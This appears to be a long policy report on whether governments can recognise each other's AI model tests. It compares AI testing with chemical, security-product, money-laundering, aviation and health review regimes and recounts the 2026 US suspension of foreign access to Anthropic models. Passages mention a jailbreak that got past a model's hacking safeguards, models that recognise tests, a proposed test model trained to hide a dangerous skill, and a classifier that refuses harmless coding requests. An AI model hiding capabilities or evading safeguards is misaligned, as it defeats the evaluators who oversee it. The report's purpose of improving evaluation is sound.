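The Common Criteria are an international standard for examining the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to recognise certificates issued under it, and the arrangement later grew to about 30 countries. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and other members periodically check how well that body does its job.

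The standard has seven assurance levels. At the lowest, the laboratory mostly checks that the product does what its documents claim, while at the highest it examines a mathematical proof of the design. A higher level means a more thorough examination but does not guarantee that the product is secure. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through computers running it.

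Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they narrowed this to level 2 for most products, keeping recognition up to level 4 only for product types where they had agreed on a detailed common specification. They also kept the right to refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

The limit exists because testing at high levels depends more on the examiner's skill. At low levels, the examiner works through defined checks that another laboratory could repeat, while at high levels the examiner studies the design and attacks the product. A government also may not trust a foreign laboratory with its most sensitive equipment. But a smaller group of European countries recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. Their experts met regularly to compare methods of attack, so they had better grounds to trust each other's judgement.

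Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank is much closer to testing at the high levels, because both depend on how good the tester is at attacking. If the precedent holds, governments would broadly recognize each other's results on routine benchmarks, and tests for dangerous capabilities would be left to a few institutes that work together closely.

### Which conditions AI testing meets

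| Condition | Chemicals | Security products | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Detailed guidelines for each type of study | Common standard, with specifications for some products | Guidance on automated tests of models, none yet for agents or safeguards |
| Outside checks on testers | National inspectors, whom other countries evaluate | Licensed laboratories and periodic checks by other members | None between institutes |
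| Evidence that testers agree | Trials in several laboratories before a method is adopted | Stronger at low levels | One three-way comparison on easy tests, and some partial repeats |
| Records | Full study report and archived raw data | Public report, with the details held by the laboratory and national body | Shared in the joint exercises, with no general duty |
| Stable object | Same substance | Named version | Models and hosting arrangements change often |

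Outside checks on testers are the clearest gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya and a proposal in Singapore as its examples of accreditation for AI auditors or testers. Governments may also lack the staff to carry out these checks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from many countries, assessed 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation and verification.

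An inspection scheme would have to reach beyond the institutes, because a government that relies on another's result also relies on the outside organisations that helped produce it. For the February 2025 exercise, Australia drew on a national research agency, a university institute and three smaller organisations, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

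Changes to AI models are less of an obstacle to relying on another government's test results than they seem. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, and an AI institute can likewise state which version of a model its result covers and the date. Other governments would only have to check the result before the developer replaces the model.

### What optimists and sceptics can each point to

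People who favour recognition can point to the pilot, where three teams found the cause of a puzzling gap within weeks. Much of the variation comes from settings that evaluators can record and copy. Several institutes already use the same free software. The hacking exercise suggests that some choices people worry about, such as the exact prompt, make little difference on some tests.

Allies do not need perfect agreement to act on a warning. If the British institute shows that a model broke into a common banking program, Canada can check the finding by reading the transcript or repeating the attack once. One confirmed success proves that the model can do it. Allies could begin to rely on each other's alarming findings very soon, provided whoever makes a finding is allowed to share it.

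Reassuring findings are much harder to pass on. A finding that a model could not do something depends on how skilled the testers were and how hard they tried, and no single transcript can prove it. Yet a government needs such a finding if it is to skip its own test.

Sceptics would also say that the pilot was too easy. It used an open model, public questions and a maths test on which the model already scored close to full marks. The teams agreed after they had seen each other's answers and code, but an ally that receives a secret result will have neither. Agents, unreliable judges and models that recognise a test all make the task harder, and the published exercises have done more to identify these problems than to solve them.

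For now, the sceptics have the better case on dangerous capabilities. No published exercise has tested whether two institutes working separately would reach the same verdict on a frontier model, so nobody has shown whether they would.

A blind trial could settle much of this. Five institutes would get the same three models under code names, with 400 hacking tasks that none of them had seen. They would agree on the set-up beforehand, run every task five times, and submit their results to a neutral body before discussing them with each other. Five runs should be enough, because in July 2025 further attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty. With 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two institutes' scores is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would stand out.

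Each institute should test models under three code names, two of which secretly refer to the same model. If an institute gives those two very different scores, its results are too unstable to compare with anyone else's. The other model should have a dangerous skill that its makers have trained it to hide unless someone asks in a particular way. If an institute declares this model harmless, other governments should give little weight to its findings that a model is safe.

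In a second round, each institute would test the same models with its own methods, as it would in practice. Optimists would be right if the institutes landed on the same side of an agreed threshold nearly every time in both rounds, and most of them found the hidden skill. If they agreed only in the first round, allies could recognise only results from a fixed set-up. If they disagreed even in the first round, each government that can afford it should keep testing for itself. The institutes would have to repeat the trial with new models at least once a year, because a method that works on this year's agents may fail on next year's.

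## Whether peer review between governments works without legal force

A blind trial could show whether an institute tests well, but not whether its government secures access to models, passes on warnings or acts on bad results. Allies who rely on each other's findings also need to know these things, which peer review could show. But nobody has proposed giving reviewers the power to order a government to do better, and scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how much a review can achieve without that power.

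### Two theories of why governments comply

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally try to keep their agreements. They admit that statistics can't prove this, since nobody can say how many peaceful years on Iraq's border with Jordan would offset its invasion of Kuwait, but they give reasons to expect it. A government can refuse to sign an agreement that conflicts with its interests, and its ministries usually argue over the text for months before it signs. Afterwards, officials tend to follow the agreement because following rules is how ministries work and because nobody has time to weigh the pros and cons of every promise again.

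On this view, governments that break their commitments are rarely cheating. The agreement may be vague, or the changes it requires may take years. Often a government lacks the means to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change what power stations and drivers do. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and seldom used. The remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and enough openness for others to see what is going wrong.

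Much of this applies to AI. The Paris Call's promise of tests "where appropriate" is very vague. A government that commits to testing frontier models also has to get private companies to cooperate, as governments did with sulphur dioxide.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments mostly comply with their agreements but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. Similarly, governments may comply so well because they avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

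The important factor is therefore the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The victim can respond by abandoning its own cut for a while. Two periods of this punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is plausible for many kinds of agreement.

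Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, so compliance was easy. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to retaliate against violators. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships but had no good way to punish violations, and the United States, Japan and Italy all built ships over the limits.

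The dispute is hard to settle with compliance records alone. Simmons, who reviewed later research, points out that governments write treaties for a purpose, so the effect of the treaty is hard to separate from the effect of wanting the result. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention complied perfectly with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

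### The G7's 92% on AI

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports that G7 members complied with the assessed AI commitments at an average of 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects over the history of the summits. Kirton, who works with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders jointly promise.

The group's analysts choose some commitments from each summit and check what each member did about them over roughly the next year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The analysts average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%. If every member complied only partly, the G7 would score 50%.

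At the 2024 summit in Apulia, G7 leaders promised to try to make AI good for inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four strong actions for full marks (+1), such as funding research on AI and jobs or setting up retraining programmes. One to three strong actions, or several weak ones such as attending meetings, earned partial marks (0). Seven of the eight members got +1 and France got 0, for an average of 0.88, or 94%. A government could earn these marks with programmes it would have run anyway, so a high score is little evidence that the commitment changed what it did.

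The 92% average does not include that commitment. It covers only four others of the 127 that Kirton counts, which include some on quantum technology in 2025. The four scored 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%. A fifth score of 50% would have lowered the average to 84%.

The wording of the promises matters more than their small number. One of the perfect scores was for a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". The 94% was for a 2021 aim to "rally all partners" around a shared approach, and the 75% was for a 2018 promise to promote retraining. Downs and colleagues would consider these easy promises to keep, since none of the three required a member to overrule a company or show another government something it preferred to keep secret. The score is decent evidence that G7 governments take some action on AI after a summit, but it is no basis for predicting whether they would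 keep a promise to let allies test unreleased models.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs more demanding reviews. G7 leaders created it in 1989 to stop criminals from using banks to disguise their profits. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories, most of them through regional bodies, have agreed to follow its standards, which are not legally binding.

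Under the 40 recommendations, countries should criminalise money laundering and the financing of terrorism, require banks to check who their customers are and who really owns a company, and set up an office to receive reports of suspicious transactions. About once a decade, a team of experts from other governments and international organisations reads a country's laws and then visits to question officials and banks.

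For each recommendation, the team rates the country's rules as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also rates how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The country can contest the draft, and the members debate the report before the FATF publishes it.

The FATF gives a country with enough failing marks time to improve. If the country does too little, the FATF puts it on the grey list of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what it has to fix. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off that list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on it, with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco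 from 'grey list'*, 2026). The black list contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

In its June 2026 statement, the FATF (2026) asked countries to take its grey list into account when they analyse risks, and not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money migrants send home. Any real cost to a listed country therefore has to come from banks and investors. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that they do impose costs, because the list gives them a simple measure of a country's risk. Although the FATF's rules may lack legal force, banks have a reason to use the list because they have legal duties at home, and their own regulators punish careless checks. In a 2023 talk, Morse gave the example of Standard Chartered,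 which had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches.

### What listing does to money and to laws

Researchers disagree about how much money a grey-listed country loses. The FATF lists countries because their rules are weak, and weak rules may put investors off even without a listing, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would be misleading.

| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
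|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows about 15–16% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same kind of bank flows, with the full set of listed countries | No clear effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

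Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated Morse's analysis with the listed countries it had left out, and the effect disappeared. They later found no effect on investment or World Bank aid either. One explanation is that large banks can buy detailed information about individual customers, so a crude list of countries is less useful to them.

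*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) used a statistical method to choose which of many other possible causes to control for. It also describes an earlier study of monthly payment records from 2004 to 2014, in which listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and after the FATF published its decision. Inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points when the decision was published. Countries that left the list regained only 40–70% of what they had lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

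The two studies that express the loss as a share of GDP differ by a factor of roughly three to six, and another careful study finds no loss. The payment records are perhaps the most persuasive evidence, because a nervous bank would act on payments first. Some harm seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for it.

The effect on legislation is much clearer. Around 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, the year before the FATF began its current lists, and over 100 had them about six years later. Morse estimates that almost every listed country adopts such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries. Banks in listed countries often lobbied for tighter regulation of themselves, which banks rarely do.

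The pressure works because listed countries knew exactly which laws would get them off the list, so it is not surprising that they passed them. It does not require a large financial loss. A finance minister who believes the country will lose its banking links has a reason to act, even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that it won't.

### Good marks, weak practice and powerful friends

Governments pass laws against money laundering more readily than banks check their customers. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime, yet banks often fail to screen customers properly. In one experiment, political scientists posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification,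 and firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens.

The FATF introduced its marks for practical results partly to deal with this. These marks are harder to award than marks for legislation because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings show that countries came under pressure, not that crime fell.

Critics also object to which countries are listed. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been listed and finds that listing falls disproportionately on the Global South. Afronomicslaw points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, all major centres of financial secrecy, have never been listed. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) questions whether the listing process is free of politics and bias. A critic quoted in ZNetwork's *A Western Financial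 Whip Was Just Lifted From South Africa's Back* calls the removal of the United Arab Emirates early and unjustified, though that is an opinion rather than evidence of a deal.

Compliance costs may explain part of the imbalance. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) suggest that the fixed costs may be prohibitive for smaller and poorer countries, which supports Chayes and Chayes. Lack of money cannot explain the American record, though. In 2016 the FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant on finding out who really owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF has never listed the United States. It did threaten to suspend Turkey, one of its own members, and Turkey then changed its law. The FATF probably treated the two countries differently because banks everywhere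 could manage without Turkey but not without the United States.

### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. It started with voluntary assessments in the 1990s and made the audits compulsory in 1999. It has now audited nearly all of its 193 member states.

ICAO's auditors, some of them on loan from national authorities, work through several hundred questions to check whether a country has the right laws, enough qualified inspectors and a procedure for fixing the problems they find. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers as the country's score. If auditors find an immediate danger that the government does not quickly correct, ICAO also publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can, because its founding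 treaty does not oblige them to accept a foreign safety certificate that falls below the minimum standards.

In January 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thailand's aviation department had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services there. The Thai government set up a new aviation authority, hired British advisers and examined its airlines again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's safety rating until 2025.

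Thailand had both a strong reason to improve and expert help, so the case is consistent with either theory. Japan's restrictions probably explain why Thailand improved so quickly, because a country that depends on tourists cannot ignore the authorities that decide whether its planes may land.

The audits did not prevent a serious failure in the United States, which builds many of the planes. The country had scored far above the world average, and other governments relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators had left much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Allies who rely on American tests of American AI models could face the same problem. Reviewers of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation might find good staff and sound procedures and still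 miss a bad decision about one model.

### Health preparedness before Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced joint external evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government volunteers, scores its own preparedness and then hosts a team of foreign experts for about a week. The government and the team agree on scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) in areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. More than 100 countries had completed an evaluation by the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, including Japan, Canada, Germany and the United States, which has since left the WHO.

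COVID-19 then reached almost every country. In 2020 researchers compared the scores with how quickly countries detected and responded to the virus and how many people died, and found no correlation. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found that measures of preparedness, including these evaluations, did not meaningfully predict infection or death rates. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other. The United States, which had received high scores in 2016, later had one of the highest death tolls in the world.

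Poor countries with few laboratories probably missed many infections and deaths, which would make well-prepared countries look worse by comparison. A 2023 study that corrected for undercounting and for the age of the population found fewer deaths in countries with high scores, but it used a private index rather than the WHO's evaluations. The scores may have had some value that the early studies could not detect. Even so, evaluators who could count a country's laboratories could hardly predict whether its president would listen to scientists. An AI review would have the same trouble predicting whether a minister would delay a popular model because of a bad test.

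Countries with low scores faced no consequences. Many wrote action plans after their evaluation but struggled to fund them.

### Which features seem to do the work

| Feature | Money laundering | Aviation safety | Health preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Reports and lists | Scores and serious concerns | Reports with scores |
| Outside assessors | Yes | Yes | Yes, by invitation |
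| Cost of a bad result | Banks may reduce business | Other countries may restrict flights | None |
| Technical help | From international lenders and regional bodies | From ICAO and other authorities | From the WHO and donors, often short of money |
| Main evidence | Many new laws, weaker practice | Thailand rebuilt its regulator | Early studies found no link with Covid-19 results |

All three regimes publish results, use outside assessors and offer some help, so these features alone cannot explain why only two of them changed government behaviour. The most obvious difference is that, in those two, banks or other governments could penalise a country for a bad result. Three regimes are too few to prove that this made the difference, especially as passing a law is much easier than stopping a pandemic. But the pattern supports Downs and colleagues. The Financial Stability Board fits it too, because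 it publishes its reviews but imposes no penalty, and its members have left important reforms unfinished.

Outside audits and technical help still matter. Japan could act on Thailand's failings because outside auditors had found them and could describe them precisely. Technical help then let Thailand fix the failings instead of only suffering the consequences. Company self-reports under the Hiroshima framework give no one a basis for action comparable to those audits.

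### What an AI version would cost, and whom

An AI counterpart to the FATF would publish a list of countries that let developers release frontier models without independent tests, or that have no working channel for incident reports. Buyers of AI models would have to put pressure on the listed countries, as banks do with the FATF's list. They would probably ignore the list unless the law gave them a reason to act on it, so allied regulators might require hospitals and banks to make extra checks on models from a listed country.

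If that country were the United States, American developers would lose some sales, but a hospital in Lyon would also have to pay for the checks or use a weaker model. Few allied governments would accept this for long. If the list instead named a small country that mainly buys AI, developers might stop selling there, which would hurt its citizens. In a similar case from finance, Morse describes how for a time no foreign banks would serve Vanuatu and Nauru, partly because of the cost of money laundering checks, and warns that poor people in fragile states can lose access to the financial system.

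Aviation offers a fairer approach. Visiting experts would audit each government's testing body, and allies would stop accepting results from any that failed. A developer in that country would then have to let another institute repeat the test before selling its model for sensitive uses. The developer would bear most of the cost, and could avoid it by pressing its own government to test properly, much as banks in listed countries pressed for new laws. But this would work only if allies required a test and had someone able to repeat it, and most of them currently have neither.

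The cheapest form of peer review would be a counterpart to the WHO's evaluations. A government would invite a small team to examine its institute and its plans for an AI emergency. The host would lose some staff time, and richer allies would have to pay for any improvements that poorer ones needed after a visit. Canada, which has no recorded model runs in the Network's published exercises, could learn a lot from British visitors in a week.

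### The case for voluntary review anyway

Many allied governments are in the position Chayes and Chayes describe. They want to test models and share warnings, but they lack staff, legal powers or a clear idea of what they have promised. Canada and Italy want better testing teams even without the threat of sanctions. A review could identify what each government lacks, and a published report could help the responsible minister get money for it.

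Voluntary arrangements can also become stricter. ICAO's audits were voluntary at first and later became compulsory, and the FATF reviewed its members for about a decade before it published its first blacklist in 2000. By then it had experienced assessors and a standard that members had tested on themselves. If allies put off reviews until the United States accepts penalties, they may wait a long time, and they would have no assessors ready if it did.

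The opposite danger is complacency after a good score, which the American health evaluation may have caused. Reviewers could reduce this danger by examining events rather than plans, and by returning every year instead of every ten. They could ask when the institute last requested an unreleased model and whether it got one, how many days passed between a company's last serious warning and the first call to an ally, and which finding last delayed a release. If the United States refused to answer, the other governments could still publish their own answers, including the dates of any requests that Washington had not answered.

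## What happens to shared arrangements when alliance relations change

Governments that plan peer reviews and joint tests assume they will still be cooperating next year. In AI, that cooperation depends mostly on the United States, which in June 2026 cut its allies off from two of the most capable models in a single evening.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including small AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that wanted to find flaws in software they depend on.

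Three days later, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

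According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but did not describe the specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials.

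The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique produced only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws.

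The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* offers a better argument for the order. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 would have been too dangerous too if users could easily get past its safeguards. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order was probably an overreaction.

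The June events may also have had as much to do with Anthropic as with foreigners. The company was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon, and Chatham House treats the events as the latest development in that dispute. But within weeks OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation.

### How the allies reacted, and how access returned

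Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider.

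Macron shared the fear behind the order. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) quotes him saying that others might use such models "to attack them or attack us". He objected to the order itself, which treated allies like everyone else. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

The restrictions also hurt Americans, which probably helped the allies. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against them. Defense One (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. According to SC Magazine UK, the legal AI start-up Legion went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

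If Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, the models would have stayed available in the United States and fewer people there would have complained. Allies were lucky that Americans lost access too, and they should not count on that happening again. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations had access at first.

On 26 June Lutnick let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

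Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that under the terms of the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company offered American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Allied governments regained access to Fable 5 after the dispute, but Anthropic's announcement did not make them the same offer.

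Mythos 5 took much longer to reach Europe. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, days before the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, when a newer version was already out.

### What the order meant for allied evaluators

Ordinary users who lost access could switch to another tool, but evaluators could no longer study the model, just when their findings would have been most useful. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so its staff were among the few outsiders who could have judged whether the jailbreak was serious.

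The order barred access by any foreign national, and Chatham House says it affected AI institutes outside the United States. The British testers could still read their old results, but while the order was in force they could not try the Amazon technique on Fable 5 or check the repair. Allied ministers had no official body to ask for a second opinion on the American decision.

For the rest of the year, access for allied evaluators came and went.

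| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| April | The British institute tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Before 9 June | It helps test Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June to 1 July | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute |
| Early September | The British institute has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release |
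| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request to hold back new models |
| 11 and 12 October | The Telegraph, then the British government, report that early access will continue |
| 1 December | The British institute publishes tests of three OpenAI models |

The April test showed how much trust the British institute had earned. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Five months later, Mythos 5.1 became the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

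Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the September hold lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute waited longer for Anthropic's model, Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days when The Telegraph reported the change of policy.

According to Stan, an American official told Politico that reviewing models first was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The British test of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy if American agencies had already finished reviewing the model. On that reading, Washington wanted to go first rather than shut Britain out. But nobody had told the British how long the American review would take.

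The institute appears to have regained genuine access. In the December tests, it ran three OpenAI models against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, which a company allows only for a tester it trusts. The publication does not establish whether all the tests took place before release.

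Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that Britain would test the latest models. When asked whether this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### American policy since 2025

The events of 2026 followed a change that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Earlier summits had concentrated on safety, but in Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity and did not deal properly with national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls the draft vague and fluffy. Refusing to sign it was therefore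 weak evidence of hostility to testing, though Vance's speech was stronger.

Both countries then renamed their institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shamir and Khullar see the changes as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and competition. Lutnick told the American centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security and to help industry with voluntary standards. An institute can do a lot of useful testing under those instructions.

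In February 2026, NIST announced that the centre would aim to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. This is a normal aim, since every government sends officials to international bodies to advocate for its interests. The centre also kept working with the other members on testing methods, although the United States missed their joint exercise on agents.

The centre's loss of standing within the US government should worry allies more. The executive order of 2 June spread model testing among several security agencies instead of giving the centre the main role. Days later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. The centre, which is the allies' partner in the Network, now has less influence in Washington and perhaps less freedom to tell them what it finds. The National Security Agency also has close allied partners,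 but they are intelligence agencies rather than AI institutes.

Friendlier signs have followed. The United States warned Britain about the encryption weaknesses, and its treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting in November, although it did not sign the Paris Call. On this record, the administration is willing to work on methods and to warn its closest partners, but avoids commitments that would limit its choices.

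The November 2026 elections may change some of this, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Congress could give the centre more money and a legal duty to publish its findings or share them with allies. Some oversight already has support in both parties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that included mandatory independent audits of frontier developers.

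However, President Trump can veto such a law, and he keeps control over export orders and most decisions about sharing secrets. A friendlier Congress could make the centre a better partner, but it could not guarantee allies access to a model.

The United States will also lead the G7 in 2027. It could drop the high-level group that ministers discussed in October, or turn it into a channel for its own partners programme. In late 2025 the administration said it would not invite South Africa to the G20 meetings it was about to host, which shows that a host may try to exclude even a member. But in May 2020, when the United States last led the G7, also under Trump, it dropped its objections to the Global Partnership on AI and joined, and American officials presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China. Allies may have more success next year with a plan that Washington can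 present as its own.

### Keohane's argument and the case against it

Political scientists have long debated what happens to shared arrangements when the leading state changes its policies. After the Second World War, the United States built much of the system that governed trade and money. According to one influential theory, such a system needs a dominant state to pay for it and keep order, so it should decay as that state weakens.

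Robert Keohane disagreed in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that governments often miss deals that would benefit all of them because they don't know enough about what the others are doing, and because negotiating every deal from scratch takes a lot of time and effort. An institution reduces both problems. It collects information about members' conduct, which makes cheating easier to spot and a good reputation more valuable. It also brings the same officials together repeatedly under agreed rules, so each new agreement takes less work.

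Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes it easier to set up an institution. But once one exists, keeping it is much easier than replacing it, so members have a reason to hold on to it even if it is imperfect and its founder has become weaker. The Network fits this description quite well. Its members already know each other and use some of the same software, and if one left, the others would keep those relationships and tools.

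In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued instead that powerful states shape institutions to suit themselves, and that institutions have little independent effect on what those states do. He also argued that governments worry about relative gains, meaning whether a partner benefits more than they do. If he is right, the United States will stop sharing models as soon as sharing seems to threaten its lead, whatever the Network has agreed.

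Keohane was writing about a dominant state that was losing strength. In AI, the United States remains very strong but may lose interest, which is harder on the others because it can also withdraw access to its models. Keohane also never claimed that institutions create cooperation between governments with no common interests. Both theories therefore allow for an order like the one of 12 June. They differ on what happens to the rest of the arrangement, and two earlier disputes with Washington give some evidence on that.

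### New Zealand after 1985

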